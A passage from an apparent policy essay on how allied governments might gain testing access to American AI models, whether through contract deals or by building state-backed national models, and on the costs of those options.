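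A country has much less reason to worry about retaliation if it makes an offer instead of a threat. The US government has little reason to punish an ally for buying American AI, hosting a data centre or finding flaws in a model's safeguards. Testing access is a small concession for a developer compared with the value of a national contract, so a government could plausibly get it as one clause in a larger deal. However, the deal would not protect that government from another American order.

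The last option is for allies to build their own model. *Against Comparative Advantage* compares this to South Korea's steel industry, which the World Bank dismissed in 1969 and called the world's most efficient in 1981. The essay proposes state-backed laboratories that would improve on the best open-weight models and give countries a fallback, while access to American models remained the priority. Leicht also accepts a fallback, perhaps Mistral for the European allies, so his disagreement with the essay is mostly about how much to spend. He fears that governments will protect a weak national model and put off negotiating for a better one. The steel comparison has a weakness, because steelmaking changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up, while the best AI models improve every few months.

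An allied model would give testers full access to at least one advanced system and let them work with the people who trained it. But they would not learn from it what the newest American model can do, and they can already practise on open-weight models for much less. Leicht imagines a government putting a couple of hundred million into such a project. At $13 million a year, $200 million would pay for a 20-person testing team for 15 years.
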